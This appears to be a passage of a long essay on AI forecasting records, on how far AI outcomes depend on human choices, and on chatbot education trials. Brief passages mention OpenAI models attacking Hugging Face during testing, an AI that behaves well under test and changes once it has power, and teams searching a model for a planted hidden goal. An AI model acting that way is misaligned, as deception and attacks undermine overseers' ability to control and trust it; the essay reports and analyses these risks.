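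The respondents were an unusual group. Most had no more than a few years of experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The data don't link their success to a belief in fast progress. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better than the others, but the difference wasn't significant.

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), used the scenario's numerical predictions to estimate that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had described.

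In the scenario, takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would instead start after 32 months and end after 51, or run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 0.65 is an average of results that vary widely. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on the weighting. Giving all 15 predictions equal weight yields a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. The group deserves credit for grading itself in public and for reporting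 an error in a graph it had originally shared, but it chose both the predictions and the weights.

Even with this feedback, their forecast dates have moved back and forth. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had predicted slower progress from the start, three of the authors moved toward its slower forecast during 2025, and two of them moved back early in 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that timelines have shortened slightly further. A forecaster can be roughly right about the current pace of progress and still be uncertain about the arrival date by several years.

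The broadest current evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five, so solving four more problems was enough to reach the score expected by the end of 2030.

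A second forecast missed on a more reliable measure. METR tracks the length of software tasks that the best model completes 80% of the time, measured by how many hours they take a human expert. When the panel began its survey on 20 April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the gain that the experts expected by December.

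Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to the average that METR reported in 2025 for the years since 2019. At that rate, the best model would reach eight-hour tasks around September 2027. Superforecasters expected this in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030, which would require progress to slow markedly. In the 2022 tournament, people who departed from the trend line generally lost accuracy. The experts on the panel have been forecasting slower progress than the trend, which is the kind of departure that has most often been wrong.

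Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that reading a chief executive's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked well. He came up with this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new forecasts.

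This record weakens the idea that AI's pace is unknowable. Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction can correct for it, and the results mostly fell between the cautious forecasts and the bold ones. But the panel had seen AI progress exceed forecasts for years before it happened again in April 2026, so a single piece of bad luck is a less plausible explanation. Extending old trends can also mislead. Anthropic's capability index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so a projection from the earlier data would now be too low.

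### Forecasts of what AI would discover

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. The experts' median forecasts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

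Forecasters who gave low numbers cited the slow progress of the past 25 years and doubted that current models could come up with new concepts. Some also noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it pays, so their forecasts partly reflected that delay. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, according to Astral Codex Ten, but OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

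The mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky, who knows the field well, then gave a very wide forecast in a column for RTVI. He guessed that most or all of the remaining problems would be solved within five to ten years, but allowed that this might happen before New Year.

These forecasts cover when AI will solve a problem, but not what the answer will be. Matrix multiplication is a good test of whether people can predict the answer. Computers multiply matrices, or tables of numbers, in graphics, physics simulations and AI itself. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Mathematicians have worked since 1969 to lower the exponent, and before this autumn they had brought it down to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries and a computer has to write down each one. Many experts expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

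In November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. One half of the proof gives a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, and the other half shows that no method can do better for very large tables. For tables with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 32 times as many steps as an exponent of 2 would require.

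The experts were right that better methods existed but wrong about where the improvement would stop. This fits Popper's argument that nobody can anticipate future knowledge. However, the experts knew for certain that the answer lay between 2 and about 2.37. Someone planning computer hardware could have relied on that range without knowing the exact number.

Experts did better on the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians believed long before an AI proved it. Two cases are too few to show how often experts are right. To estimate that, researchers would need to record the probabilities experts give to possible answers to many open problems before AI settles them.

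### Forecasts of the effects on society

The people who came close on the benchmarks for 2025 were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, but it grew almost fivefold to $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI notes that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion.

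Respondents overestimated how many Americans would see technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent thought 2% would name computers or technological change by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had thought models would struggle to invent new threats, and they paid less attention to the fact that a model can also reach the high rating by giving real help to people with only basic training.

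Epoch AI's explanation is that forecasters have less good data on social effects to extrapolate from. Another reason is that benchmark results depend mainly on the model, while revenue, public worry and risk ratings also depend on how customers, voters and companies respond to it. An error about either the model or the response spoils the forecast, so even a perfect forecast of ability would not have prevented the error about public opinion.

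Results on jobs are only starting to come in. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the share of new hires with no more than a year of experience at the 15 largest technology companies to stay at about 7% through 2040. The share had been 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panelists blamed AI, and others the wider economy. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause. This agrees with the panel's forecast in direction, but the report covers the whole economy rather than 15 companies and doesn't establish how much of the weak hiring AI has caused.

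The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that the survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came, not how likely rapid progress was. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would have given the same answer.

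### AI systems as forecasters

If machines could forecast much better than people, they might restore some of the foresight lost to faster discovery. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, a horizon five times as long, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. As a rough guide, another gain of that size would offset a fivefold speed-up in discovery, if it carried over from world events to technology.

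So far, AI has only caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the two on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. Its later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and projected that AI would match superforecasters on data questions in June 2026, on market questions in August and overall in November.

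Those estimates, which came from extending a straight line, were nearly right but slightly late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on data questions in May, and that by July several were statistically indistinguishable from them overall.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast* (2026). The superforecasters in the comparison made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The Institute has to estimate how they would have done on today's questions, and it concedes that these estimates become less reliable over time. Good Judgment also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices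 it was given, so newer systems might also be copying market prices. The company has an interest in the answer, but these are fair criticisms of the design.

In the spring tournament reported by Metaculus (2026), ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions during the same months, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. The AI systems could not see the professionals' answers. The AI team scored −1.25 against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so neither side clearly won. The AI team had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

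The change in spring was abrupt. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists the scores from the four earlier rounds as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. If anything, these looked like a decline, so nobody could have predicted the spring result from them.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, the first to do so in an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. AI systems also took second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, considers AI systems close to the best human forecasters. Its author, a professional forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had argued a year earlier that they could not compete. The article attributes their performance more to their capacity for work than to their judgement. In half an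 hour, an AI system can do research that would take the author a week, including reading election results in Amharic.

The speed of AI forecasts could be useful even if they never become more accurate than human ones. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company offers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. When events move quickly, a planner who can afford a new forecast every morning can notice changes much sooner.

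How much more accurate forecasts can become depends on the p(1 − p) term in the Brier formula, which is the error that even a perfect forecaster can't remove. If the best humans have already removed most of the rest, better machines will soon reach that limit. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasts about sport and films, takes roughly this view, because prediction markets in the study beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately match their teams closely, so sport is a bad guide to politics. The essay puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. Chaos in the atmosphere limits weather forecasts to about 15 days, but nobody knows what the limit is for world events.

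AI systems that make forecasts have their weakest record on the questions that matter most for the singularity. They underestimate AI progress, as people do. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of a later event, which are the questions people need answered when choosing between policies. The Institute is now testing them on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. There is almost no evidence on forecasts several years ahead, since the Metaculus Cup covers only four months.

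### Forecasting past a threshold

Forecasts have so far been scored only in a world where people ran the laboratories and made most of the decisions, and forecasters who do well have learned how that world behaves. If smarter-than-human AI changed the causes of events, we could not judge from their past accuracy how well they would do afterwards. The 1960 population formula, for example, failed after three good decades. A poor record before such a change would not prove that forecasts about what follows must fail either, since someone can misjudge when a technology will arrive and still be right about its effects.

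We can't even use the forecasting record to judge whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment that could provide some indirect evidence from the past. Researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then have it forecast what came next. A system that knew nothing after 1750, for instance, could try to predict the effects of the steam engine. If it did well on the decades before industrialisation but badly on everything after, that would be a measured case of forecasting failing at a major historical change. If it got the broad effects right, the strong claim that the singularity makes the future unpredictable would be much less convincing, although the comparison is imperfect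 because the steam engine could not think.

The tournament's next large group of questions will be settled in 2030, the last year of Vinge's window. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

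## How far the results of AI depend on how people use it

Forecasting records provide evidence about whether the future is predictable, but little evidence about whether it depends on human choices, because someone can forecast an event correctly without knowing whether anybody could have prevented it. Hardly anyone denies that decisions about AI make some difference, but people disagree about how large the difference is and whose decisions make it.

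### What it means to depend on a choice

An outcome depends on a choice to the extent that its probability differs between the options. For an outcome O and two options A and B,

dependence = P(O if someone chooses A) − P(O if someone chooses B)

If a patient has a 90% chance of recovering with a drug and a 60% chance without it, the choice of treatment changes the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points. If the chance is 90% either way, recovery doesn't depend on the choice.

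These are the probabilities that O would happen under each option, which can differ from how often O happens among people who chose that option. For example, students who ask a chatbot for answers might get low marks even if asking does no harm, because weak students ask more often. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the options at random.

An outcome can depend heavily on both people's choices and the technology, just as a harvest depends on both seed and rain. It makes no sense to ask which of the two produced the wheat. So evidence that choices matter doesn't support the second half of the human-choice claim, that the technology itself does not determine the outcome.

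How much the outcome depends on a choice also varies with who is choosing, and humanity as a whole can have control that no single member has. Suppose a disaster happens if at least one of ten companies takes a certain risk, and each has an independent 50% chance of taking it. The disaster is then 99.9% likely. If all ten refuse, the probability falls to zero, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what they do together. If one company refuses and the other nine are still as likely to take the risk, the probability falls only to 99.8%.

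Finally, people may not know which option is better. If one of two identical buttons opens a door and the other jams it permanently, the outcome depends on which button someone presses, but knowing this doesn't help them choose.

### Four kinds of choice

People who say that the outcome depends on how humanity uses AI may mean any of four choices. All four arise when a school has a chatbot.

| Choice | Who makes it | Example |
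|---|---|---|
| Use | The person at the keyboard | A student asks for the answer or for an explanation |
| Design | The developer | The chatbot gives full solutions or only hints |
| Deployment | An institution | The school allows the chatbot in lessons but not in exams |
| Building | Companies, investors and governments | Somebody trains the underlying model, or nobody does |

A student can change how she uses a chatbot tomorrow, but a company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download. How developers build and design AI also limits what users can do later. So someone can believe the future depends heavily on how developers design AI and very little on what users type into it.

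### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue at length that the results of AI depend on human choices. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They reject technological determinism, particularly the idea that AI is an agent that decides its own future.

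Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the steps between a new AI method and its effects. Companies have to turn the method into products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are over two years old, but people can still have a tool without relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and think this would be true even if the methods improved arbitrarily fast.

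They make a similar argument about misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used to sell a product or steal passwords. The harm comes from how an attacker combines the email with other steps, each of which may be harmless on its own. They therefore want the main defences to be email filters, secure browsers and trained staff, and they support regulators who focus more on how AI is used than on how it is developed.

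Self-driving cars are their best example of institutions choosing well. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after moving faster, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media is their counter-example. People can correct a bad choice only if they can tell it was bad, and the effects of recommendation algorithms are harder to trace than the cause of a car crash. Researchers still disagree about what these algorithms do to society, and regulators have been slow to act.

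The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI is enough without also giving it the right aims. The dispute over speed matters because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people having time to notice problems and respond. Their focus on deployment also leaves out harm that a model can cause before any customer has decided how to use it, as when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing this summer.

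They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because the best human forecasters are already near the limit of how accurate such forecasts can be. AI systems now roughly match those forecasters, so the prediction is close to being tested. If AI systems become clearly better, that will weaken one reason for expecting people to remain in control.

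Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI much more advanced than today's, but of what comes after it they write, "We do not know." At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers. So they accept that there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast, but expect that limit to move forward as events unfold. They recommend making society more resilient, which means better able to cope with developments that nobody expected. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they suggest that the word "normal" may have led some readers to misunderstand their view of predictability.

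### The United Nations' version

In the foreword to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report *A matter of choice* (2025), UNDP administrator Achim Steiner makes the broader claim that people, not machines, determine which technologies thrive, how they are used and whom they serve. He calls predictions of an AI utopia or dystopia disempowering and misleading because they hide that present decisions are shaping the future. Narayanan sat on the advisory board, so this endorsement of the view is not entirely independent.

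Steiner also says that AI's impact will be defined "not by what it can do" but by decisions about design, development and deployment. This is a mistake, because the impact depends on both. What AI can do determines which options people have. For example, nobody had to decide whether to let students use chatbots for their homework until chatbots could do it.

According to UNDP's web page, the *Human Development Report 2025* examines what choices people can make "instead of trying vainly to predict what will happen". People can choose between two policies without forecasting what will happen, but they still have to predict what would happen under each, which is often harder. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* says that UNDP recommends an economy in which people work with AI rather than compete against it, human involvement from design to deployment,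 and modernised schools and health systems. Each recommendation relies on a prediction that the policy would make people better off than its alternatives.

### Steering the direction of technology

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that societies can choose which technologies they get, and that inventions don't automatically enrich ordinary workers. According to a review from the Independent Institute, they think wages rise with productivity only when workers' marginal productivity goes up and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

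Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, retells an old joke that shows how it differs from average productivity. The factory of the future has two employees, a man and a dog. The man is there to feed the dog, and the dog is there to keep the man away from the machines. Average productivity, or output per worker, is enormous, but a second man would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise wages to attract one.

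Johnson told MIT News that British workers struggled for a hundred years to get any share of the gains from textiles and railways. But in the United States after the Second World War, growth benefited most people. In *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, Acemoglu credits the change in Britain to political reforms that brought real democracy and legal trade unions, and says it would be naive to rely on the benevolence of technology leaders. In an article for the Institute for the Future of Work, he calls for the goal to be "machine usefulness" instead of machine intelligence.

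In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skill more valuable. They sort tools by whether they automate tasks, let novices match experts, raise the productivity of labour or capital, or create new tasks for people. Only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. They think firms invest too little in it, partly because developers have the wrong incentives and partly because of an ideology that favours automation. They consider nine kinds of remedy, from tax reform to intellectual property rights in workers' expertise. These choices belong to governments, employers and developers rather than to individual users.

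Critics doubt that anyone can steer so precisely. A review of the book on the economics blog Noahpinion finds the central claim poorly supported and says the historical examples don't show that technologists hurt workers by inventing the wrong things. The economist Joshua Gans also wants technology to improve welfare and reduce inequality, but he says in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that he still doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" means after reading a paper written to explain it. This is a practical problem because a government that subsidises pro-worker AI has to recognise it in advance, and the same program can help one employee do a harder job and let an employer dismiss another.

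Businesses often say that competition forces them to automate. *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, by Gans, reports their answer that firms in countries with stronger labour institutions choose differently and still compete globally, which Gans finds compelling. This is good evidence that more than one path is possible, but weaker evidence of how much effect the institutions themselves have, since countries also differ in their industries, schools and wealth.

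*Three AI Futures* applies this reasoning to the singularity. The article considers a merger of people with superintelligent machines unlikely, but warns of an "automation singularity" in which uncaring machines subjugate people. It attributes this risk to ordinary decisions, such as measuring productivity by speed, monitoring staff and replacing customer service with robots that allow no exceptions. This singularity would result from how people deploy AI, without an intelligence explosion. The article lists many worrying practices but doesn't measure how much any of them contributes.

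### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish school

Schools can test two versions of an AI tool side by side, whereas nobody can rerun the Industrial Revolution under different laws. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11.

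Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. A teacher first went over a topic the students had already studied. The students worked through practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

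Only the practice period differed between classes. One group had course notes and textbooks. Another had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its prompt contained the problem and an instruction to help the student. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window, but its prompt also contained the correct solution, a teacher-written list of common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but never the full answer.

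The school assigns students to ordinary classes at random, and Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to the three groups. They excluded honours classes from the main analysis because the school doesn't fill them randomly. That left 839 students, with 320 in the textbook group, 242 using GPT Base and 277 using GPT Tutor. Independent graders marked the work. The table adds the estimated effects to the textbook group's average.

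| Group | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Students with the tutor did 127% better than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam. The 17% gap is 5.4 points out of 100, and the standard error implies a 95% range of about 1 to 10 points, so the harm is fairly well established but its size is uncertain.

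The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the harm. It was often wrong: when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But if wrong explanations had misled the students, they should have done worst in the exam on the problems that GPT Base usually got wrong. Its errors in logic lowered their practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores for the matching exam problems. Errors in arithmetic lowered practice scores about as much, though students should have found those easier to catch. The most likely explanation is that many students were copying its answers. Their messages fit this, since those with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor increasingly attempted the problem and asked for help.

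This trial tested the chatbot's design, though people often cite it as proof that results depend on how people use AI. The researchers varied the instructions to the chatbot, not to the students, and the students' habits changed in response. The trial also can't show why the design worked, because GPT Tutor both had the right answers and withheld them, and the effects of the two can't be separated. And the design worked in a room where staff made sure nobody opened another website, whereas a student at home who finds the tutor annoying can switch to a plain chatbot in seconds.

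The students also misjudged the effects. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam when they hadn't. If users can't see how a tool affects them, they may not choose the use that serves them best.

### What other trials found

Later trials have not consistently supported the lesson suggested by the results in Turkey, that a good tool makes students work before it helps them. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students only a textbook, an AI tutor available only after they had read on their own, or the same tutor without restrictions. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, slightly more than the plain chatbot had lowered them in Turkey. Students with unrestricted access did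 significantly better than those who had to read first.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and identified 52 with strong evidence about cause and effect. They found that students seem more likely to learn when they ask AI to explain unfamiliar material than when they have it do their work, but that neither use helped consistently.

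Some of the trials conflict directly. In one, 199 American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer with an explanation than from one that first offered encouragement and hints, roughly the reverse of the result in Turkey. In another, American middle-school students using an AI tutor made a significant gain on the material they practised only when the software required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. A trial with 211 American undergraduates found that those who studied an unfamiliar technical topic with AI knew more a week later. The gains lasted better among students who had asked the AI for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays, but the students chose how to use it, so other differences between them might explain the result.

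Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than the type of tool. The teachers in Turkey wrote guidance for each problem, while other tutors generated their own. Most papers are preprints, most trials with students took place at universities, and none shows whether gains last long term.

Sometimes the consequences of using AI fall on someone other than the user. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI tool for preparing lessons. These teachers' students lost 0.11 standard deviations of intrinsic motivation, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among students whose teachers had performed below the median. Most teachers used the tool to produce materials, which they accepted with few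 changes.

Together, these trials strongly suggest that a language model's effect on learning varies. But a rule such as "make students try first" helps in one setting and hurts in another, so people's choices can affect the outcome even when they have no reliable way to tell which choice is better.

### Is technology neutral?

Philosophers have debated a more general version of the human-choice claim, that technology is neutral and only its users do good or harm. Joseph Pitt defended a form of it in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the slogan that guns don't kill, people do. He argued that values are things people hold and act on. Someone who examined a road or its plans would find measurements, stone and concrete, but no values. Designers have reasons for their decisions, but so many people with different aims contribute to any large project that saying the object embodies their values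 tells us very little.

The best-known opposing case is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), by the political theorist Langdon Winner. His most famous example was a set of bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses built them low to stop buses, which made his public park at Jones Beach hard to reach for poor and Black New Yorkers, who often had no car. If this is right, the bridges restricted their access to the park regardless of what drivers on the parkways thought about race.

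In 1999, the sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged the story. He pointed out that buses and lorries were not allowed on the parkways anyway, that low bridges were common on roads of this kind, and that people could reach the beach by other routes. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper pointed to a timetable for buses to the beach. In 2017, the historian Thomas Campanella found a little support for the case against Moses when he measured bridges on one of his parkways and found that they were about a foot lower on average than those on comparable roads nearby.

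The effect of the bridges doesn't depend on Moses's motive, which is still uncertain. While the ban on buses was in force, higher bridges would hardly have changed who reached the beach. If the state had lifted the ban, the low bridges could still have kept buses out. A design can preserve a decision long after the people who made it have lost the power to enforce it. Caro's source, an aide to Moses, made this point when he said that laws are easy to change and bridges are hard to tear down.

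Winner gave other examples that don't depend on a hidden motive. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester to save labour. It was so expensive that it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. He also argued that some technologies require a particular kind of politics. Any country that has an atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command to guard it, however democratic the country is otherwise.

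Pitt could accept the facts about the tomato harvester and still deny that it contained values. His thesis, which may well be true, is about what objects are made of. The human-choice claim depends on a different assumption, that the same range of results is equally open to people whatever the design. The trial in Turkey is evidence against that assumption. Students with either version of the chatbot were free to think for themselves, but changing a page of instructions to the chatbot changed what most of them did. Its design made copying more likely, whether or not the software contained values.

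The results depended on more than the chatbot's design. Some students with the plain version asked for help instead of answers. And if the school had cared only about correct homework, and not about the exam, either version would have been a success.

### From today's tools to superintelligence

The education trials measured differences of a few points on an exam taken shortly after practice. The researchers could rewrite the chatbot's instructions between sessions, the school could take the laptops back, and GPT-4 could not resist either. Perhaps none of this would be true of a superintelligence, especially one with aims of its own. The trials show that design and deployment matter while people are in charge, and they make it plausible that use does too. But they are not evidence about whether people will stay in charge.

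A simple calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose that wise use raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 80% if people remain in control of advanced AI, and makes no difference if they lose control. If the chance that they remain in control is c, then

dependence on use = 20 percentage points × c

With these invented figures, wise use makes a difference of 18 points when c is 90%, but only 2 points when c is 10%. More trials like the one in Turkey could improve the estimate of 20 points, but not the estimate of c.

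The way developers design and build AI affects c, the chance that humans keep control of it. If the chance of a good outcome is 70% with human control and 10% without it, safer design that raises c from 50% to 90% would raise the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 64%, a gain of 24 points. On these numbers, the design choice matters more than any choice users make afterwards, and developers have to make it before anyone can observe the result.

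Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the set-up. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, and they expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones. On their view, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be given a factory to run. This is a sensible account of how careful organisations behave, and if it is right, c stays high. But it works less well for a system that behaves well during tests and changes once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look for it by inspecting a system's internals and by using other AI. Four teams searched for a goal planted in one of Anthropic's models, and their work shows that inspection can succeed, at least on a model no smarter than its inspectors.

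## Whether competition leaves people a choice

Companies and governments make decisions about AI separately, and each has to consider what its rivals will do. Vinge thought this made the singularity unavoidable, if it is possible at all, because rivals would overtake anyone who held back. He argued that every advance in automation brings some competitive advantage, whether economic, military or "even artistic". Each competitor therefore has a reason to take the next step, even if nobody wants superintelligence.

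This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. Vinge thinks each company is free to refuse, but that its refusal won't matter. That is roughly right for one company among many, but it would matter if they all refused. His argument therefore also depends on his claim that they never would, and history offers some evidence about that.

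### Is the future already written?

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization. The essay compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than the captain of a ship. It argues that machines that can fully replace workers will arrive whatever any one developer decides, and that a developer can only choose whether to speed them up or leave the job to somebody else. This conclusion suits Mechanize's business, but it could still be true.

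One piece of evidence is that societies with no contact developed along similar lines. People in the Americas invented farming, cities and writing separately from people in Eurasia. But the similarity is loose. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia, and the Incas ran a large empire without it. Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but never built carts.

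Simultaneous invention is better evidence. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the United States patent office on 14 February 1876. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, reported on 264 such cases in 1961. He thought this was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries made by one person would have been made by several if the others had not stopped work when they heard the news.

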